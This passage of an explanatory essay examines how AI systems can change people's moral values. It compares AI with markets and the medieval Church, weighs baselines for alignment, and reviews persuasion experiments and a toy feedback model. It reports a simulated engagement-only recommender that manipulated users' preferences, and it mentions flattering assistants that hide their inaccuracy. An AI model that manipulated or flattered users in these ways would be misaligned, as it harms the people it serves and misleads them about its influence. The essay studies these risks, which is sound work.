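| Engagement only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| All three | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The first recommender looks better by users' current preferences. But it had shifted those preferences to ones that were easier to satisfy, and users would have found its content worthless before the shift. The second recommender avoided most of this but got about 30 per cent less engagement. The researchers invented these users and designed the simulation to reward manipulation, so the figures do not show how often real recommenders manipulate users.

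This repair answers the objection from history, but the comparison values may still be bad. Kanwal and Tran propose five limits on how AI systems may change people, one of which caps how far and how fast preferences can move from where they would be under a comparison policy. They acknowledge that no intervention is an inadequate comparison when people's existing preferences involve discrimination, addiction or violence. The right comparison also depends on the setting. For a system that teaches children, it might be a human tutor, since children who learn nothing are not a neutral standard.

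Small changes can also add up across versions. Suppose developers allow each version of the village assistant to move the average gift by up to 2 points from its level at release. Ten versions could move it by 20 points without any of them breaking the rule. The same can happen if villagers use assistants from several companies, since each company treats the others' influence as part of the baseline. A fixed date prevents this, because developers have to compare every version with the same record.

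A baseline from a fixed date shows how much values have changed in total, while a comparison with similar people who do not use the system shows how much of that change the system caused. If gifts rise by 4 points in a village that uses the assistant and by 3 points in a similar village that doesn't, the assistant probably accounts for about 1 point. This comparison becomes harder once almost everybody uses AI, because people without an assistant still talk to people who have one.

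### Values people would keep after learning their history

Another repair is to accept that all values have a history and keep those that people would still endorse if they knew that history. One of Kanwal and Tran's other limits, reflective endorsement, requires that people not reject what has happened to them when they look back on it. By itself, this limit would allow Bob's conversion, because the converted Bob is glad of it. To rule it out, Kanwal and Tran also need the cap on influence and another limit that forbids making people's factual errors worse.

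The test is stricter if people know how their values changed. If Bob learned that the system had shown him conspiracy material because it would raise his ratings, he might well feel cheated and change his mind. A villager who learned that she became more generous to strangers after a road brought traders might be glad of the road. Unlike her generosity, Bob's new views depended on his not knowing why he was seeing the material.

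The test works less well for values that people keep after learning where they came from. A universalist may learn that markets helped make her one and conclude that markets did some good. A clan elder may learn that his loyalty suits a society where relatives own land together, and think that this is a good way to live. Both pass, because each judges the history with the values it produced. The test can rule out values that depend on false beliefs or concealment, but it cannot choose between two coherent moralities.

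People would also need an accurate account of where their values came from, and nobody has one. Estimates of how much the Western Church loosened kinship differ by a factor of about four, depending on how researchers adjust for shared ancestry. An AI system that supplies the account can slant it by choosing which estimate to present.

Some alignment researchers go further and would have AI systems serve what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Eliezer Yudkowsky called this idea coherent extrapolated volition in 2004. Carroll and colleagues classify it as choosing one privileged set of preferences, and they see nothing wrong with it if the choice is right. But somebody has to decide what counts as thinking clearly, and that is also a judgement about values.

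### Several baselines instead of one

Developers could also use values from several dates instead of one. Carroll and colleagues propose a strict version, in which a system may act only if the result is at least as good as having no system under every set of preferences the person could come to have. In the village, the assistant could remind a farmer to pay a trader on the agreed day, because this would be acceptable under the values of 1985, 2005 and 2025. It could not urge him to give the trader more than custom required, because that might be unacceptable under the values of 1985.

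This rule's weakness is that each added baseline can only shorten the list of permitted actions. For Bob, the list is empty, because his original self objects to the conspiracy material and his converted self objects to its absence. Carroll and colleagues accept that a system following the rule will often have to do nothing, and suggest that developers should then ask whether to build it at all. The rule would also have blocked many changes that people now welcome. For example, an assistant that argued against slavery would have violated the rule if judged by the values of the American South in 1850.

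Averaging values across dates avoids the paralysis. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues that people whose values change should decide by a weighted combination of the values of their past, present and expected future selves. In the village, equal weights on the three dates give an average gift of 32 per cent, the same as the 2005 value. A weight of 80 per cent on 2025 and 10 per cent on each of the others gives about 36. But somebody has to set the weights, and people who disagree about which date to use will also disagree about how much weight each date should get.

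Comparing several baselines is probably most useful for finding out where a question is contested. If the baselines agree, the assistant can go ahead with some confidence. If they disagree, it can tell the farmer that customs have changed and leave the decision to him. A baseline from a single date, or an average of several, would not prompt it to do this.

### Whose values are on record?

All these repairs assume that developers know what people valued before AI. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* separates three problems: deciding what the target should be, finding out what people want, and dealing with targets that change. Choosing a pre-AI date mainly addresses the third. Finding out what people wanted before AI is hard because some of them left far more evidence than others.

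Developers train language models mostly on human-written text, much of it in English. Suppose 20 per cent of a country's people are urban universalists who write 80 per cent of its online text. A model that reproduced that text perfectly would give universalist answers 80 per cent of the time, even though 80 per cent of the country's people might be particularists.

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an evaluation that compared five OpenAI GPT models with nationally representative surveys. The models' answers resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries, whichever country the researchers named in the prompt. Many of these countries spent centuries under the medieval Western Church, and their people buy nearly all of their food, so they are close to one extreme of both the kinship and market histories that researchers have linked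 to moral psychology. According to the paper, when the people rating a model's answers come mostly from WEIRD populations, their ratings favour one set of cultural assumptions over others.

More recent models show a similar bias. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) gave ten personal dilemmas to GPT-5.4 and to Claude and Gemini models, in seven languages and for ten countries, and compared 840 responses with the World Values Survey. On the study's scale, the responses were on average 0.76 more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was widest for Nigeria, at 1.85, and was 0.82 for India. It was wider in dilemmas about marriage and the roles of men and women, where kinship rules matter most. In dilemmas about authority at work, the responses were less individualist than the survey answers.

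Japan was the only country for which the models' responses were less individualist than the survey's, by 0.43. The audit attributes this to traditional stereotypes of Japan that no longer match how Japanese people answer the survey. If that is right, Japan's values had already changed, and the models had absorbed an outdated description of them. The audit collected 28 responses per country from each model, too few to conclude much about any one model in one country, but the average bias is very unlikely to be due to chance.

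Surveys are a better record of values than online text because they include people who write little, though they still reflect the questions that researchers thought to ask. Alignment research often does not ask people about their values at all. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. A person's choice between two chatbot answers records which one she liked better that day, but not whether she would lie in court for a friend, or why.

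Smart and colleagues also describe researchers replacing human raters with synthetic data and with AI models that judge other models. This strengthens the case for keeping records from before AI, because later records may contain the preferences of earlier models as well as those of people. But Smart and colleagues worry that the shift will leave people fewer ways to contest the values in AI systems. A fixed survey has the same drawback, because the villagers' grandchildren, born after the last interview, could not correct it unless somebody asked them the same questions.

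## Is AI's influence on values different from that of markets and the Church?

AI's influence on values differs from that of markets and the Church, but less than it might seem. A conversation with a chatbot can change people's opinions within minutes. Most of that change fades within months, and there is little good evidence so far that chatbots change people's moral values for long. The more important differences are that a few companies run the most popular systems, and that developers train these systems partly on the preferences of people the systems influence. A system's outputs may therefore come to match people's views partly because the system has changed those views.

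### The case that AI is one more institution

If people's values have always depended on the institutions they live under, AI looks like the latest of these institutions. Nobody asked the Arsi Oromo whether they wanted a garrison market to change how they dealt with strangers. A teenager who doesn't ask a chatbot how to handle a quarrel will get advice from a friend, a priest or a magazine, and that advice will influence her too.

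Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans gave this view its best-known form in 2025. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026), they argue that large AI models have more in common with markets, bureaucracies and the printing press than with intelligent agents. A chatbot's answer condenses the work of many writers, much as a price condenses the choices of many buyers and sellers, and both lose detail. *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023) also compares language models to printing, which probably contributed to the Protestant Reformation. Many Protestant societies later dropped the ban on cousin marriage, so printing may have helped to undo one of the rules that researchers credit with shaping European psychology.

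Deliberate influence on values is not new either. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools set out to teach tolerance and fairness, and that public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. Most people regard this as part of these institutions' purpose.

This is a good argument against condemning AI's influence simply because it is influence. But it does not show that the influence is acceptable, because people also restrict the institutions they live with. Many countries teach children in school not to smoke, and also ban tobacco advertising. The comparison with printing is also incomplete, because AI systems can produce ideas that nobody has given them. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that it estimated a human would choose one time in 10,000. It had found the move by playing against itself.

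### What AI changes, and for how long

An opinion concerns one thing, such as a tax, while a moral value is a general goal that guides a person in many situations. Rahman, Sadek and Desai explain in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) that a value matters mainly in relation to the person's other values. If a chatbot convinces a woman that a carbon tax would not hurt the poor, she may stop opposing the tax and still care about the poor as much as before.

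Most of the evidence concerns opinions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), online participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to 1,000 pounds. AI still moved participants 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 8.2 points further than members of the public did.

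AI seems to have won by writing more, and faster. It averaged 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. Printing also let people spread far more words than before, so this finding partly supports the continuity view, although a pamphlet cannot answer its reader's objections.

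In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect was still detectable, but someone it had moved from 40 to 53 would typically be back at about 42. The effect of human persuaders had almost disappeared. In another experiment, participants could give some of a one-pound bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to AI gave 21 pence more than a control group, and those who talked to professional canvassers gave 7 pence more. When participants received a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable, so the conversations apparently increased giving that day without making people more generous.

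Smaller studies have measured moral judgements. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people recruited through the University of Hong Kong to rate how immoral certain acts were. One act was a manager promoting a relative who performed badly, which a particularist might excuse. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings, and talked to a second chatbot about non-moral matters. The first chatbot argued for leniency on acts a participant had rated above the middle of the nine-point scale, and for strictness on acts rated below it.

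In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people each discuss 20 dilemmas with one of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. One version reasoned from moral rules and the other from total well-being. The researchers estimated how much each participant leaned towards rules and towards consequences a week before the conversations, immediately after and two weeks later.

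Rahman and colleagues came closest to measuring values themselves. They asked 200 American adults to advise strangers on real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in a city where a partner does not want to live. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or promote any values. The others read a fixed AI-written summary. Participants also rated how much they resembled people in short descriptions, a measure of how highly they ranked personal aims, such as achievement, against social ones.

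| Study | Measure | Change straight after | Change later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Agreement with a policy (0–100) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |
| Teng and colleagues, strict chatbot | How immoral an act is (1–9) | +1.25 points | +1.48 points after two weeks |
| Teng and colleagues, lenient chatbot | How immoral an act is (1–9) | −0.39 points | −0.53 points after two weeks |
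| Lyu and colleagues | Gap between the two groups in leaning towards rules | 0.90 standard deviations | 0.53 after two weeks |
| Lyu and colleagues | Gap between the two groups in leaning towards consequences | 0.98 standard deviations | 0.73 after two weeks |
| Rahman and colleagues | Priority of personal over social aims | 0.37–0.51 standard deviations | About zero, one task later |

Teng and colleagues write that their effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but the growth could easily be due to chance. Their chatbot also always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer a second time. They report that further analyses rule out this drift as the explanation for their effects. But if a general value had changed, participants who became more lenient about an act would probably also have wanted to punish it less, and they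 did not clearly do so.

Lyu and colleagues call the decline in their effects slight, although the gap between the groups shrank by about 40 per cent for rules and a quarter for consequences. Participants also judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so they may have remembered the arguments. The second experiment provides better evidence of a general change, because the shifts carried over to judgements of contested public policies. This is close to Bowles's test of whether a change appears in situations unlike the one that produced it.

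The change that Rahman and colleagues measured failed this test, because it had disappeared by the time participants reached the next dilemma. But the chatbots in their study were not trying to persuade anyone, and the conversations lasted ten minutes at most. They cite a 30-minute exercise without AI whose effect on values was still detectable four weeks later. The change they measured was also not a move towards either universalism or particularism, since the social side of their scale combines concern for everyone with attachment to tradition.

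None of these studies followed people who use a chatbot every day for years. East Germans lived under communism for four decades before researchers measured how long their views lasted, so comparing that with how long the effects of a 14-minute conversation last gives little evidence of which influence is stronger.

### Comparing AI with older institutions

The table compares the influences on six points.

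| Point | Markets and the Church | AI | Basis for the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Weeks for some opinions, perhaps centuries for family customs | Minutes for opinions, unknown for lasting values | Evidence for opinions only |
| Intention | Effects on moral psychology were mostly side effects | Either deliberate or accidental | Evidence that both can happen |
| Number of separate actors | Many traders, or many bishops and kings | A few large companies | Evidence on use, argument about effects |
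| Visibility | People seldom notice | People seldom notice, but companies have records | Some evidence |
| Ease of leaving | Hard | Easy now, perhaps harder later | Argument |
| Whether the influencer's target adapts | Yes, often slowly | Yes, through training | Argument and models |

AI is probably faster at changing opinions. The British share traders had six weeks to change their views, whereas AI moved opinions on a policy in one 14-minute conversation. The studies used different scales, but the difference in time is large. The effect over years depends on whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. If each conversation about an issue produced a lasting shift of 1.9 points, ten would produce a shift of 19, but if each one only restored what had faded since the last, ten would leave about as much as one. Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the questions for future research.

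Companies that build AI systems write down how they want them to behave, whereas medieval bishops did not set out to make Europeans more individualistic and stallholders do not set out to make their customers fair. Tomašev and colleagues mention such documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also describe traits such as honesty and curiosity. These rules are mainly about the system's conduct, not its users' values, but the experiments suggest that its conduct can affect their values. Lyu and colleagues moved people in opposite directions with the same underlying model by giving it different principles. A company can also change those principles overnight, while no pope could have changed what every parish priest said that quickly. We can only guess whether companies will use this power to change users' morals, but the experiment by Rahman and colleagues suggests that some influence occurs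 even when they try to avoid it.

The number of separate actors matters because rivals can offset one another's influence. The medieval Church was a single organisation, but its popes disagreed, its bishops made exceptions and kings made their own rules. Teng and colleagues cite an estimate of 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could tilt public debates by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone has equal access to the models. Competition between companies might not produce much variety. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, models from three companies moved people's priorities in almost the same direction.

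AI's influence can be hard to notice, as the Church's was. Few Europeans could have traced their trust in strangers to a council of bishops. In the experiment by Teng and colleagues, participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one. Teng and colleagues conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, although the ratings are only indirect evidence of this. Companies can record every conversation with a chatbot, while historians have to infer medieval marriages from cemetery DNA, but outsiders cannot always study the companies' records. Hackenburg and colleagues published only 24 example transcripts, because the rest often contain personal data and could help somebody train a more persuasive model.

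AI seems least like the Church in how easily people can leave it. A medieval villager could not choose another church's marriage rules, and a household that buys all its food cannot easily stop, but anyone can close a chatbot. Tomašev and colleagues assume in their model that people use an assistant less as its picture of their values becomes less accurate, though they note that a flattering assistant can hide the inaccuracy and keep people using it. Leaving would also become harder if people relied on AI for most of their information. In the model's basic settings, the lag in people's values grows from 40 steps to 90 if half of what they learn about their changing circumstances reflects the assistant's picture of their old values. These results come from a mathematical model, and no study here measured how hard people find it to give up an assistant.

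### When the system learns from the people it changes

The last point in the table is easiest to see in a toy model, which is only an illustration. Let v be how strongly people believe in treating strangers like relatives, from 0 to 1, and let a be the corresponding value in an AI system. At each step, people move a fraction k of the way towards the system, and the system moves a fraction m of the way towards people:

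new v = v + k(a − v)

new a = a + m(v − a)

Each step adds k(a − v) to v and takes m(a − v) from a. The quantity m·v + k·a therefore never changes, because it gains mk(a − v) and loses the same amount. Once v and a are equal, both must be:

(m·v₀ + k·a₀) / (m + k)

where v₀ and a₀ are the starting values. Suppose people start at 0.3 and the system at 0.7, with k = 0.05 and m = 0.2. Both end at (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7) / 0.25 = 0.38. The table compares this with a fixed institution, which never adapts, so m = 0.

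| Step | People, with an adapting system | Adapting system | People, with a fixed institution | Fixed institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The fixed institution changes people much more, drawing them all the way to its own value, but the adapting system closes its gap with people sooner. A developer who measured only the gap would conclude that the system had learned what people value. Only a record of people's starting value would show that they made a fifth of the adjustment, moving from 0.30 to 0.38.

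If the system starts where people are on average, with a₀ = v₀ = 0.3, neither value changes, but this can hide changes in individuals. Suppose half of the people start at 0.1 and the other half at 0.5, and one system serves them all from their average of 0.3. The average stays the same, but over time everyone ends up at 0.3. The particularists become less particularist and the universalists less universalist, even though the system's value always matches the average.

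Markets and churches adapt to people too. A shop stocks what sells, and the bishops of 1215 narrowed the marriage bans because people could not follow them, so the Church was never quite as fixed as the table shows. AI differs in how people judge its success. Developers often treat agreement with people's preferences as the sign that an AI system works, whereas medieval bishops did not think a marriage rule was correct just because villagers already wanted it.

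The result also depends on what else influences people and the system. Suppose friends, work and family pull people slightly back towards 0.3 at every step, as the fading effects in the experiments might suggest. The system then follows them, and both eventually return to 0.3. If instead nothing pulls people back and the developer pulls the system 1 per cent of the way towards 0.7 at every step, both eventually reach 0.7. People's distance from 0.7 would halve about every 360 steps, and the gap between them and the system would stay very small.

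Tomašev and colleagues model both kinds of pull together. In one case, two groups live in circumstances that favour opposite values, +1 and −1, and the developer's values sit at 0. With the basic settings, and a pull from the developer as strong as the assistant's rate of learning, the groups settle at +0.5 and −0.5, which halves the difference between them even though they never meet.

The argument for the feedback loop still combines parts that were observed separately. Teng, Lyu and their colleagues measured how far people move towards a system, which corresponds to k. Developers also train systems on people's preferences, which corresponds to m. But none of these experiments retrained a model on the people it had changed and then let it influence them again. The toy model also assumes that people always move towards the system, but some may react against it, a limitation that Tomašev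 and colleagues acknowledge in their own model.
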